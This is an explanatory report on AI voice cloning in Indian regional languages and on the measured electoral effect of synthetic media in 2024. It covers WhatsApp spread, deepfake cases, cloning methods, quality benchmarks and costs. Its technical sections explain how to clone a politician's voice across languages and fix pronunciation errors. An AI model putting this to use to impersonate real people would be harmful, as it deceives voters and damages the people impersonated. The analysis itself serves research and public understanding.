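# Voice Cloning in Regional Languages and the Measured Effect of Synthetic Media on Elections

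## The 2024 Indian election, WhatsApp and what counts as an effect

Voice cloning uses artificial intelligence to produce new speech that sounds like a particular person. The software learns a voice from recordings and can then read out any text in that voice, sometimes in a language the speaker does not know. In India's 2024 general election, parties openly used cloned voices to telephone voters, recreate the voices of dead leaders and translate speeches. Forgers also used them to fake statements by actors, news presenters and politicians. It is much harder to establish whether these voices changed what anyone believed or how anyone voted. The same is true of synthetic media in general, meaning audio, images or video that generative AI has made or altered.

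### The election and its languages

Voting for the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June 2024, and officials counted the votes on 4 June. The Election Commission of India's *Atlas 2024* (2025) lists 979,751,847 electors, up from 911,950,734 in 2019. Voters cast 646.4 million votes, according to News On AIR's *EC Releases Comprehensive Data on 2024 Lok Sabha Elections* (2024), a turnout of about 66%. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) of Prime Minister Narendra Modi won 240 of the 543 seats, down from 303, and stayed in office with its allies' support.

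Each seat elects one member, who represents about 1.8 million electors on average. *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) gives 57,784 electors for the island seat of Lakshadweep and 3,779,596 for Malkajgiri, the largest seat. No candidate can meet more than a small fraction of an electorate that size. The law caps spending by candidates (at about $113,000 in the larger states) but not by parties, and the paper puts total party spending at $16 billion. About $50 million of that, or roughly 0.3%, went on AI-generated material.

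Language makes the distance greater. The *Census of India 2011* (Office of the Registrar General, India, 2018) grouped the country's mother tongues into 121 languages, 22 of which are listed in a special schedule of the constitution. Hindi is the largest, with 528 million speakers, more than 43% of the population. That total includes dozens of related tongues, such as Bhojpuri (51 million) and Rajasthani (26 million), and only 322 million people gave "Hindi" itself as their mother tongue. Next come Bengali (97 million), Marathi (83 million), Telugu (81 million) and Tamil (69 million), which Indians call regional languages because each belongs mainly to one state or region. The census figures overstate the barrier somewhat, since many people understand Hindi as a second language. Even so, a prime minister who campaigns in Hindi is not speaking the mother tongue of more than half the country.

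Voice cloning appeals to campaigns because it can translate a candidate's words, as an interpreter does, while keeping the candidate's voice. Modi had shown an interest in reaching speakers of other languages well before the vote. Counterview's *AI's positive role during Indian polls* (2024) describes him asking a crowd to put on earphones for his speech at an event celebrating the ties between Tamil Nadu and the northern city of Varanasi. During the campaign, an AI translation tool called Bhashini let listeners follow his Hindi speeches in regional languages in real time, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*.

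### Clones, deepfakes and cheapfakes

For elections, it is more useful to define a deepfake narrowly, as synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. One example is a video that was circulating on 18 April 2024, the day before voting began, in which the film star Ranveer Singh criticised Modi. In the original footage, Singh praised Modi. People also use the word more loosely. Dhanuraj and his co-authors apply it to any image, video or audio that someone has edited or generated with AI, even if the person shown does not exist. Their definition would include the computer-generated newsreaders that two Indian parties launched in 2024.

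A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. A video that spread in late May showed fake exit-poll graphics while a clone of the news anchor Sudhir Chaudhary's voice predicted victory for a candidate in West Delhi. This clone was part of a deepfake, but voice clones can also be used without deceiving anyone.

A voice clone is authorised when the person consents or, if the person is dead, when their party or family does. In February 2024 the AIADMK, a party in Tamil Nadu, posted a minute-long clip on its official account in which its former leader J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016, appeared to speak. Supporters would not have mistaken it for a new recording, so any effect it had did not depend on deceiving them about who was speaking.

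A cheapfake is misleading media that someone makes without AI, by cutting, slowing, mislabelling or reusing real footage. In January 2024 Kanav Sharma, an electrician in the Himalayan town of Mandi, shared a video of riot police dragging young men away. The captions said the men had attacked a Hindu procession in Mumbai, but the footage came from a protest in Hyderabad two years earlier, and the forger only had to write a new caption. Within ten minutes of Sharma's post, the video had reached WhatsApp groups with more than 1,700 local members. The case comes from an investigation by the news outlet Rest of World and Digital Witness Lab, a research group at Princeton University, which the Pulitzer Center carried in 2024.

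### How a clip travels on WhatsApp

A great many Indians get their political news from WhatsApp. Estimates of its Indian users in 2024 range from 400 million (the Pulitzer Center investigation) to more than 500 million (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Commentators had labelled the 2019 general election the "WhatsApp election". By then parties had appointed organisers called WhatsApp *pramukhs* (heads) at polling-booth level. Each ran groups that passed material from a state office down to the village, so a single message could reach tens of millions of people within hours.

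Every member of a WhatsApp group receives whatever any other member posts. Members can forward messages to other groups, and a feature called communities lets one administrator post to many groups at once. In Mandi, a town of 26,000 people at the last census, administrators with ties to the BJP ran more than 400 groups. Some were for farmers, doctors, traders, former soldiers or particular castes. Others looked non-political, such as a group for keeping the town clean that had a BJP member as an administrator. Unnamed party leaders told the *Deccan Herald* newspaper that the network could send a message from Delhi to anywhere in India within 12 minutes, a claim that nobody outside the party can check.

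Outsiders cannot check what circulates on WhatsApp because it encrypts messages end to end, so only the recipients' phones can unscramble them. The company cannot read the messages either, and there is no public feed to search. For years, researchers have studied what users of Facebook and Twitter see, but Garimella and Chauchard (2024) point out in *WhatsApp Explorer* that there is very little comparable evidence for WhatsApp.

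According to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, each message contains a hidden counter that goes up when someone forwards it but doesn't record who did. At five forwards, the message gains a double arrow and the label "Forwarded many times", and users can then forward it to only one chat at a time instead of the usual five.

Researchers rely heavily on this mark because it identifies viral items without anyone having to see the whole network. It is a crude measure, though, because the counter travels inside the message and tracks the length of a chain of forwards, which gives little indication of how many people received it. An administrator who posts a clip directly to 400 groups reaches a whole town with the counter at zero. Users can also copy a message and paste it as a new one, as Rest of World's reporters saw people in Mandi do. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and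 colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and found that 59% of the duplicated content that should have carried the mark did not.

That leaves two ways to see inside WhatsApp, one of which is to join groups. Rest of World joined 18 of the at least 142 groups in the BJP's Mandi communities, along with nine local groups outside them. Digital Witness Lab then studied 20 groups over four weeks and collected 8,169 messages, 751 of which had been forwarded at least twice. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) used data from 5,839 Indian groups between March and June 2019. The researchers still called their estimate of how far messages spread a "lower bound", because they could see only part of the network.

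The other way to collect WhatsApp messages is data donation, in which users agree to share their own. Garimella and Chauchard consider it the only available way to study private groups, since only a member can give access to them. In their procedure, a fieldworker visits a volunteer, who scans a code with their phone. The tool then lists the volunteer's groups that have at least four members and at least 15 messages in the past two weeks. The volunteer unticks any they would rather keep private, and software removes names and numbers and blurs faces before the researchers see anything. The messages cover up to two months before the visit and two months after it.

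Asking volunteers to share their group chats gets much closer to what ordinary people receive than joining public groups does, but it still leaves large gaps. One-to-one chats are never included. Volunteers may well leave out the groups most useful for studying propaganda, and people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. When a study reports prevalence, the share of messages that are synthetic, the figure therefore describes only the groups the researchers reached. Nobody has a figure for all of India, and nobody can calculate one from WhatsApp's records, because the company does not know what the messages contain. Some cloned voices also reached voters outside WhatsApp. Counterview describes voters answering phone calls from an AI imitation of their local representative.

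### From clip to result

Fears about misinformation and deepfakes were high before the vote. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying it. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares this warning with what followed. *Don't Panic Yet*, also published by the institute, quotes another forecast of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Modi had urged journalists in 2023 to educate the public about deepfakes.

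Fears like these combine several events that don't always occur together. For a clip to change an election, someone has to make it, it has to reach voters, and they have to believe it. It then has to shift their attitude to a party or candidate enough that they vote differently or stay at home, and enough of them have to do so in the same constituency to change who wins. Fewer people remain at each step, so a clip that millions have watched may change very few votes.

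Researchers disagree about where the chain is weakest. Simon and Altay's *Generative AI and elections* puts the main bottleneck at the second link, because voters already have more political messages than they can take in, and a fake has no effect if nobody sees it. AI makes a clip easier to produce but not easier to distribute. This argument fits India less well, because a party with 400 WhatsApp groups in one small town has largely solved distribution. But the party can send an old video with a new caption through those groups just as easily, so it is not obvious what AI adds. Most of the false material in 2024 was of this simpler kind, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's Experiments with AI in the 2024 Elections*, and a study of viral messages in Uttar Pradesh found that only about 1% contained AI-generated content.

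The third link works differently for authorised clones. A voter who hears Jayalalithaa's cloned voice knows that she is dead, but the clip can still stir loyalty or grief. In such a case the voter has to believe the message, and tests of whether people can spot a fake don't measure that. Some harms also occur outside the chain. A politician who dismisses a genuine recording as AI-made benefits from the existence of deepfakes in general, even if nobody has made one of him. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend.

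*Don't Panic Yet* reviews many studies finding that party loyalty, often formed early in life, filters what voters hear, and that campaign messages change few voters' attitudes or votes. Much of that research is American. Indian voters have loyalties to caste and religion as well as party. It would be surprising if those were easier to shift, but the American research does not show whether they are.

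The last link, from votes to seats, is the least proportional. The BJP's share of the national vote fell by only 0.8 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, from 37.36% to 36.56%, but it lost 63 seats. The result across 543 separate contests depends on where votes move and which parties form alliances, and a small national swing can hide large local ones. A tiny average effect therefore does not rule out a clip mattering in a close seat. The national result also does not measure the influence of synthetic media, because too much else changed between the two elections.

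No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain.

| Kind of evidence | Links it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports | That someone made a clip, and sometimes that it spread | How many voters saw it, and what they made of it |
| Counts | Reach: how common synthetic items are in a known set of messages | Belief and everything after it |
| Experiments | Belief and attitude, and sometimes voting intention | Whether people would have met the clip in ordinary life |
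| Surveys | People's own account of what they saw and believed | Whether that account is right |
| Calculations | Whether a given effect could change a result | Whether the figures fed into them are sound |

Of these, only experiments can readily show cause. Researchers randomly assign people to see a clip or not, and the persuasion effect is the average difference between the groups afterwards, in percentage points or points on a scale. Simon and Altay note that studies which ask people how persuasive they find a message report much larger effects than studies which measure whether their attitudes have changed. Experiments also usually guarantee that participants watch the clip, but outside the laboratory people have limited attention and may not watch it.

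Surveys can mismeasure exposure to fakes because people fooled by a good fake cannot report having seen one, while people who suspect everything report too many. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Researchers can also estimate whether a clip could have changed the result in a seat by multiplying the share of voters who encountered it by its persuasion effect and comparing the product with the winning margin. This estimate is only as reliable as the exposure figure, which outsiders cannot observe directly on WhatsApp.

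## How a politician's voice is cloned in a regional language

Making a fake clip of a politician speaking a regional language has become much easier. In 2020 a campaign needed a human impersonator to make a politician appear to speak a dialect he did not know. By 2026 software could do this from a few seconds of his speech. Quality still varies among Indian languages, and a clone that garbles its words or sounds like someone else is unlikely to persuade anyone.

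### From a recording to a new sentence

Cloning begins with a sample of the politician's speech, which is easy to find online. In few-shot cloning, engineers retrain a speech model on a few minutes of the voice. Zero-shot cloning leaves the model unchanged and gives it a single short sample, as *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) explains.

Software then reduces the sample to a speaker embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that summarises the voice. The software is trained to tell speakers apart, so two recordings of one person should give nearly the same list whatever the person is saying. Some newer models instead use the sample directly and continue in the same voice.

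The model also needs a script. A translator, human or machine, puts the politician's words into the target language. The speech model combines this text with the voice summary and produces a spectrogram, a map of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. A second program, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound.

One reason a voice-cloning model that works well in English can fail in Indian languages is that it misjudges how long the new sentence should last. F5-TTS, an open model that many Indian systems build on, gives the new sentence the same time per unit of text as the sample. If a five-second sample contains 60 units, a sentence of 90 units gets 7.5 seconds. But F5-TTS measures text in bytes of computer storage, and a letter in an Indian script takes up several bytes where an English letter takes one. The length therefore comes out wrong when the sample is in English and the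 new sentence is in Hindi. *Cross-Lingual TTS for Indian Languages* (Arigala, Gangwar and Umesh, 2026) reports that counting characters instead cut the share of Hindi words that came out wrong from 27% to 12%, without any retraining.

For video, a lip-sync program can then redraw the speaker's mouth to fit the new sound.

### Carrying a voice into another language

A model can clone a politician's voice in Tamil even if he speaks no Tamil and has never recorded any. It learns Tamil pronunciation from native speakers and takes only the sound of the voice from the politician. This works if the model can separate a speaker's voice from their pronunciation.

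Du, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Speaker Multi-Lingual VQTTS System for LIMMITS 2023 Challenge*, transferred voices between Marathi, Hindi and Telugu by giving their model separate codes for speaker and language. To make a Hindi speaker talk in Telugu, they gave a native Telugu speaker's code to the part of the system that plans the sounds and the Hindi speaker's code to the vocoder. In 2019, Zhou, Che and colleagues, in *A Novel Cross-Lingual Voice Cloning Approach with a Few Text-Free Samples*, made an English speaker's voice speak Mandarin using several minutes of the speaker's English and no bilingual recordings.

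The separation is never complete, and some of the speaker's accent carries over into the new language. Engineers can reduce the accent by making the model follow the text more closely and the sample less, but the voice then sounds less like the person. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Accent Analogy Guidance*, reduced this trade-off. They had a model read in one synthetic voice in both languages, so that the difference between the two readings was mostly accent, and subtracted that difference when cloning. On one system the accent score rose from 3.51 to 4.28 out of 5 with no loss of likeness. A language model gave the scores, and a panel of twelve listeners agreed with it.

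People also recognise a voice partly by its accent. *X-Voice* (2026) reports that one version of a model that clones voices across 30 languages had more standard pronunciation, but listeners found the speaker slightly less consistent. A clone of Modi speaking Tamil with flawless pronunciation might therefore sound a little less like him.

### Tiwari's lips, Modi's words and the cloned voice

On 7 February 2020, the day before Delhi elected its state assembly, two videos of Manoj Tiwari, the BJP's leader in the city, spread on WhatsApp. Both showed him attacking the city's government, one in English and the other in Haryanvi, a Hindi dialect common among migrant workers there. According to VICE's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election* (2020), a firm called The Ideaz Factory hired a dubbing artist to impersonate Tiwari reading the Haryanvi script. It trained a lip-sync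 program on Tiwari's speeches and used it to change his mouth movements in an existing video. The firm's chief strategist said its technology could not yet synthesise the voice.

The party had approved the script, so the clip did not make Tiwari say anything against his wishes, but viewers could not have known that he did not speak the language. A few WhatsApp users noticed something odd about the mouth, while the fact-checking site AltNews could not tell that the videos were fake. A BJP official said they went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people. Groups were limited to 256 members at the time, so 5,800 of them could hold about 1.5 million people. The rest of the claimed audience could only have come from forwarding, which the party could not count.

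At the Varanasi event on 17 December 2023, the government's Bhashini platform translated Modi's Hindi into Tamil for Tamil visitors as he spoke (The Tribune, 2023). The platform offers speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis, which together make up a speech translation system. It translated only the opening part of the speech, according to South First's *PM Modi's speech at Kashi Tamil Sangamam translated real time using AI* (2023). The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026) describes the event as translation and does not mention a cloned voice.

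By the spring of 2024, accounts on X carried Modi's speeches in Bengali, Kannada, Tamil, Telugu, Punjabi, Marathi, Odia and Malayalam, according to NDTV's *PM Modi's Speeches in 8 Languages, Dubbed by AI*. Deccan Herald's *Modi's southern sojourn gets AI push* (2024) reported that audiences heard his pauses and catchphrases in "the same tone and tenor", but this is a journalist's impression and does not establish that the dubs used a clone. Modi asked listeners how to improve the Telugu. Clones of his voice certainly existed by then, since *Indian election was awash in deepfakes* (Shukla and Schneier, 2024) noted that AI companies were advertising themselves with versions of his monthly radio programme in regional languages.

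A campaign can now translate a politician's message and voice it with a clone, using no actor and very little audio. *BanglaBox* (2026) describes a system that clones a voice in Bengali from five seconds of speech.

### Measuring a clone

The oldest way to test a cloned voice is to have people rate clips of it. When they rate from 1 to 5, the average is called the mean opinion score. For *BanglaBox*, 24 listeners each rated 76 clips per system for naturalness, clarity and likeness to the real speaker. Some researchers use a scale of 0 to 100 instead. Some listeners rate more generously than others, so a 4.2 from one panel may not mean the same quality as a 4.2 from another. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, therefore played listeners two clips of the same sentence and asked which was better.

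Word error rate measures whether the clone speaks the right words. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and researchers count the words it substituted, dropped or added, then divide by the number of words in the script. If the script is "the party will build a new road to your village" and the transcript is "the party will build new road to our village", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Enough added words can push the rate above 100%. The recogniser also makes mistakes, so the figure means little unless it is compared with the rate for human recordings.

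Speaker similarity compares the embedding of the clone, which is a list of numbers, with that of the real voice. The usual formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both lists. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the products add up to 8 and each length is 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. Identical embeddings score 1.

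This measure is less reliable across languages than it looks. *LASE* (2026), a study of voices that move between Indian scripts, found that the same voice's score dropped by 0.082 when the script changed, leaving it only 0.187 above the typical score for two different people. Some of the likeness that a clone seems to lose when it changes languages may therefore be measurement error.

### Results for Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali

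Arigala and colleagues ran the test closest to what a campaign would want, generating speech in nine Indian languages from four to seven seconds of English. The table shows five of those languages, using their multilingual model and the corrected character count.

| Language | Training speech (hours) | Words wrong, human recordings | Words wrong, clone | Characters wrong, clone | Speaker similarity |
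|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 121 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 0.68 |
| Telugu | 248 | 21.1% | 16.7% | 2.1% | 0.66 |
| Tamil | 178 | 25.4% | 20.5% | 3.6% | 0.65 |
| Bengali | 208 | 24.8% | 26.5% | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| Kannada | 132 | 33.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% | 0.66 |

When a speech recogniser transcribes the cloned voices, Tamil has a much higher word error rate than Hindi but the same character error rate. Tamil often joins into one long word what Hindi writes as several, so a single wrong letter makes a longer stretch of text count as an error. The recogniser also transcribed the clones more accurately than the human recordings in every language but Bengali, probably because synthetic speech has no background noise. These error rates are evidence that the words are intelligible, but little evidence of whether a Tamil voter would take the voice for a real one.

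In *Phir Hera Fairy*, Varadhan, Anand and colleagues (2025) adapted the English F5-TTS model to 11 Indian languages, creating a free system called IndicF5. They took voices from each language, generated speech in the other ten and had native speakers rate it against native recordings. The clones scored 68.2 out of 100 for naturalness, close to the 70.6 for recordings from everyday surroundings. The gap was wider against studio recordings, where the clones scored 77.6 and the recordings 89.7. A WhatsApp voice note sounds more like an everyday recording than a studio one, so a clone's flaws are less noticeable there.

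Less than a year later, IndicF5 finished last of seven systems in a comparison by Anand and colleagues, which collected more than 120,000 judgments from 1,915 listeners in ten languages. It won 19% of its match-ups, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 70% and v3 from ElevenLabs, a synthetic-voice company, won 57%. Listeners mostly preferred the clip that was more expressive and easier to understand. The systems used their standard voices, so the ranking reflects speech quality, not likeness to a particular person. Still, it suggests that the best of the paid services were well ahead of the free model.

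### Scarce recordings, dialects and English words

The English version of F5-TTS was trained on about 100,000 hours of speech. Varadhan and colleagues had 1,417 hours for all 11 languages. Listeners gave a model trained only on those hours 43.2 out of 100, and one that started from the English model 73.4. A model's general ability to produce speech seems to transfer well between languages.

They also varied the amount of speech per language. The recogniser got 59% of words wrong with one hour, 31% with ten hours and 33% with a hundred, although listeners slightly preferred the hundred-hour version. Speaker similarity stayed above 92 out of 100 even with one hour. A model thus needs much less data to imitate a voice than to pronounce the language, and most of the improvement in pronunciation comes within about the first ten hours of recordings.

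Dialects often lack even ten hours of recorded speech. The 3,248 hours that Arigala and colleagues assembled cover 24 languages, but not Bhojpuri or Haryanvi, the dialect of the Tiwari video. Varadhan and colleagues tried to work around this shortage for Bhojpuri and for Tulu, a language of the south-west coast. Each shares a script with a larger language that the IndicF5 model had been trained on, so the model could read the text aloud without training on recordings of Bhojpuri or Tulu. Native listeners rated the synthetic speech 82.0 out of 100 for Bhojpuri and 93.6 for Tulu. Human recordings in Bhojpuri scored only 67.1, which casts some doubt on their use as a benchmark.

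Indian politicians, like other Indians, also mix English into their everyday speech. Varadhan and colleagues reported that IndicF5 handled mixtures of Indian languages nearly as well as people did. But when Menta (2026), in *Praxy Voice*, gave it Hindi, Telugu and Tamil sentences containing English words in Latin letters, the error rate was 80% to 85%. The model skipped those words because its training had never paired Latin letters with Indian speech. When Menta had a language model respell them first, writing "WhatsApp" in Hindi letters, for example, the rate fell to between 14% and 27%. The test used only ten sentences per language, so the figures are rough, but the fix is easy and anyone making a clone could use it.

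Some sounds remain difficult, such as the Tamil consonant often spelled *zh*, which ends the language's own name. By Menta's measure, three commercial systems replaced it with a neighbouring sound 86% of the time, and his own system did so 71% of the time. The measure is strict, since a similar test flagged about 46% of one group of consonants in recordings of native Telugu speakers. Menta's measure is therefore more useful for ranking systems than for counting the errors a Tamil speaker would notice.

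### An agent that answers back

A recorded call in a cloned voice needs only the steps above. A two-way phone agent, like the AI representatives that called voters in 2024, also has to answer the voter quickly enough to pass for conversation. A speech recogniser turns the voter's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and the cloning model reads it out in the politician's voice. Developers can now start from VoicERA, a free set of tools for voice agents that runs on Bhashini, according to Digital India's *VoicERA Launched on BHASHINI National Infrastructure at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

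Speech recognition is the weak step in a phone agent. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compared four recognisers and found error rates of about 14% in Hindi, 20% to 25% in Bengali and 27% to 33% in Kannada. *Voice of India* (2026), which tested speech from real-world conditions, treats a 20% error rate as a rough limit for practical use, and most systems exceeded it. Even the best had error rates of 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili, another northern language. At those rates the agent gets one word in every four or five wrong, and the language model replies to the faulty transcript. The party can't check these replies before voters hear them, as it can with a dubbed speech.

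### Between the 2024 vote and 2026

The international contest LIMMITS'24 gives a fair picture of research systems at the time of the vote. Teams cloned nine speakers in seven Indian languages from about five minutes of speech each. *The THU-HCSI Multi-Speaker Multi-Lingual Few-Shot Voice Cloning System* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reported the best likeness in its track, 4.25 out of 5, and 3.97 for naturalness. These scores required retraining the model. Another entry, described in *A Multi-Speaker Multi-Lingual Voice Cloning System Based on VITS2* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), scored 4.02 for likeness, or 4.17 with extra training data.

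*BanglaBox* scored 4.47 in 2026 from five seconds of audio, a sixtieth as much, with no retraining for the new voice. The gap between 4.25 and 4.47 is weak evidence of improvement, because the two panels heard different speakers and *BanglaBox* covers only Bengali. It is safer to compare scores within the *BanglaBox* test, where the same listeners rated each system from the same five seconds. They gave 3.01 to YourTTS, the design Zhou and colleagues had built on, and 3.88 to XTTS-v2, an open model that was public before the election. *BanglaBox* beat them by about 1.5 and 0.6 points, though the researchers were testing their own system.

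*Voxtral TTS* (2026), a developer's test of its own product, reports that listeners preferred the new system's Hindi voice clones to ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 clones 79.8% of the time.

Experts disagreed in 2024 about how much weak Indian-language models had limited deepfakes. Mayank Vatsa, who works on deepfake detection at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, said in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* (Rebelo, 2024) that the lack of good speech models for Hindi and local languages had held back sophisticated fakes. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who made synthetic media for parties, said that even a ten-year-old could clone a voice. Both can be right, because Vatsa was talking about video with seamless lip-sync and Jadoun only about audio.

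Being able to clone a voice from a shorter sample matters less for politicians than for private citizens, because hours of a party leader's speeches were already online in 2024. Since then, campaigns and forgers have mainly gained the ability to produce fluent speech in languages the leader does not speak, and to do so with less work.

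## Case reports: how cloned voices were used in elections

By 2024 an Indian campaign could buy a clone of a politician's voice for a few hundred dollars. Journalists and fact-checkers documented how campaigns and forgers used such voices, and their reports are the best evidence of who ordered the clips, what they cost and whether anyone meant to deceive. In a few cases, in India and elsewhere, people also claimed that a clip had changed votes, but the evidence for those claims is much weaker.

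### Dead leaders and dubbed speeches

M. Karunanidhi led the DMK, the party that governed Tamil Nadu in 2024, and served five terms as the state's chief minister before he died in 2018. According to Al Jazeera's *How AI is resurrecting dead Indian politicians as election looms* (2024), a synthetic video of him first appeared at a media event in September 2023. On 21 January 2024 the DMK played a three-minute speech in his voice to some 500,000 supporters at its youth conference in Salem, using it to complain that the states had lost rights under Modi. Two days later, an eight-minute video at a book launch showed him praising the record of his son M. K. Stalin, then chief minister.

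Senthil Nayagam, whose firm Muonium made the book-launch video, trained a speech model on public recordings and recreated Karunanidhi as he looked in the 1990s. Local party workers supplied the script and party officials checked it. Both January videos carried an AI label and the mouth movements were slightly off, so the audience had no reason to mistake them for old footage. A DMK spokesman told Al Jazeera that the party's workers were enthusiastic. Sumanth Raman, a political commentator in Chennai, thought the speech "pretty ordinary" and noted that its audience was party men. Their applause is weak evidence of how undecided voters would have reacted.

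The DMK's spokesman said in Nation Thailand's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* that AI voices were a novelty the party wanted to use as entertainment to draw crowds. Its rival, the AIADMK, used an AI voice of its late leader Jayalalithaa to repeat her best-known catchphrase and then ask people to stand with the current party leader. Nayagam told the AFP news agency, in The Star's *Ghost in the machine* (2024), that reviving dead leaders cost less than staging rallies.

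Other families and parties did the same. In Kanyakumari, at the southern tip of India, the Congress politician Vijay Vasanth circulated a two-minute video in which his father, a member of parliament who had died of Covid, called him the rightful heir to voters' affection. His team also made AI video calls in which Vasanth seemed to speak live to people in places he could not visit, according to WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024). The video appealed openly to sentiment, but the calls depended on voters believing that he was speaking live.

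Parties also used dubbing for living politicians. Rebelo reported that when Aam Aadmi Party leader Arvind Kejriwal was in custody in March 2024, party workers used clones of his voice in Hindi and English to read out a message he had supposedly written there. The BJP's dubbing of Modi's speeches was a larger effort, aimed mostly at states where, as Deccan Herald noted, the party had been struggling.

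All five states had speeches dubbed into their main language, but the BJP's results varied. Between 2019 and 2024, the party rose from 8 seats to 20 in Odisha and from 4 to 8 in Telangana, but fell from 18 to 12 in West Bengal and from 23 to 9 in Maharashtra. It won no seats in Tamil Nadu in either election. These outcomes reveal little about the effect of the dubbing.

### Fifty million calls

The most widely repeated figure about AI in the 2024 election is that voters received more than 50 million calls in cloned voices. The WIRED report attributes it to an unnamed company, "one of the country's largest business messaging operators", which said the calls went out in the two months before voting began in April. WIRED published no call records and cited no second source. A company that sells bulk messaging benefits from a large number, and the figure counts calls made, which is more than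 the number of calls answered or people reached. When *Democracy vs Deepfakes* (DiResta, 2026) repeated the figure in the magazine India Today in January 2026, it said the calls had "reportedly" gone out and did not mention the operator.

Another supplier, the technology firm iToConnect, told WIRED that it had made 25 million personalised AI calls in two southern states, Telangana and Andhra Pradesh, in the two weeks before the general election. It had also made 20 million in Telugu for 15 politicians before state elections in 2023. These are also a seller's figures, but two sellers describe volumes of the same order, so tens of millions of calls is a reasonable estimate. The figure of 50 million is too uncertain to treat as a measurement. Even if it were exact, it would come to about one call for every 20 electors.

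Most of these calls were recordings. iToConnect's lasted 30 seconds, greeted voters by name, and asked for their vote or wished them a happy birthday or religious holiday. In Tamil Nadu, a company called IndiaSpeaks Research Lab made 250,000 personalised calls in the voice of a former chief minister. It also phoned voters in Jayalalithaa's voice, with her party's permission but not her family's. In another state, hundreds of thousands of calls used a clone of Modi's voice, made from online speeches, to endorse a local candidate. WIRED does not establish whether Modi or his party had agreed.

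Two-way calls using cloned voices worked poorly. In April 2024 the supplier Jadoun recorded a BJP organiser in Ajmer, Rajasthan, hoping to reach 300,000 potential voters with personal conversations. In the demonstration WIRED's reporters heard, the voice agent had long delays and anglicised pronunciation, and at one point it repeated a single phrase whatever the question. In calls to real voters it made things up, and in one call it spoke so loudly that it seemed to be screaming. Suppliers with bigger contracts also thought such agents were too unreliable for prominent politicians.

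iToConnect did offer evidence that the recorded calls worked. Before the 2023 state elections, it said, voters came to party offices delighted that the candidate had telephoned and used their name, and baffled party workers rang the company to ask what was going on. The story is plausible, and it suggests that some recipients did not know the voice was synthetic. But the people who came to the office were those whom the call had pleased. Nobody recorded how many hung up, or whether the delighted visitors had intended to vote for the candidate anyway.

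### What the work cost

| Item | Price in 2024 | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital avatar of a politician, from Jadoun's firm | 125,000 rupees ($1,500) | WIRED |
| Audio clone of a politician, from Jadoun's firm | 60,000 rupees ($720) | WIRED |
| One call by a human operator | about 4 rupees (5 cents) | iToConnect, in WIRED |
| One AI call | about half a rupee (0.6 cents) | iToConnect, in WIRED |
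| Cloning ten voices on a self-service website | under $5 | Jadoun, in Rebelo |

These prices are hard to reconcile with the large sums journalists quoted for the whole market. At half a rupee each, 50 million calls would cost 25 million rupees, or about $300,000, which is less than 1% of the $50 million that parties reportedly spent on AI material. The rest would have to have gone to videos, avatars, songs, translation and fees. Jadoun, perhaps the best-known supplier in the country, had earned $55,000 from five campaigns when WIRED met him.

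WIRED gives a still higher figure, $60 million, for the size of the business in authorised deepfakes. Al Jazeera had published the figure months earlier, attributing it to Diggaj Mogra of Jarvis Consulting, who estimated the market "opportunity" for the coming year. His estimate covered text messages and multilingual social media posts as well as cloned voices, so WIRED presented a forecast of potential sales as the current size of the deepfake business. Jarvis also runs the BJP's network of 20,000 call-centre operators, and Mogra was unimpressed by the AI calling systems that firms had offered him, which he compared to being promised a Ferrari and getting a Fiat.

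### Forged voices in the 2024 campaign

In late April 2024, supporters of Congress, the main opposition party, shared a clip in which its leader Rahul Gandhi took the oath as prime minister. The clip had music and a montage of Gandhi and Delhi's Red Fort, and its caption promised that this would happen on 4 June, the day of the vote count. Chowdhury (2024), in *Viral Audio Clip Of Rahul Gandhi Swearing In As PM Is AI-Generated*, ran the audio through two detection tools, and both identified a voice clone. One described it as a "very cheap AI audio clone mixed with loud BG music". Gandhi never said the words, but anyone who read the caption knew that the event had not happened, so the clip was closer to campaign advertising than to a hoax.

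Someone cloned the voice of Kamal Nath, another Congress leader, to make listeners believe he had promised Muslims land for a mosque and the return of Article 370, the constitutional provision that gave Kashmir its autonomy until 2019. Both promises would have hurt Congress with many Hindu voters.

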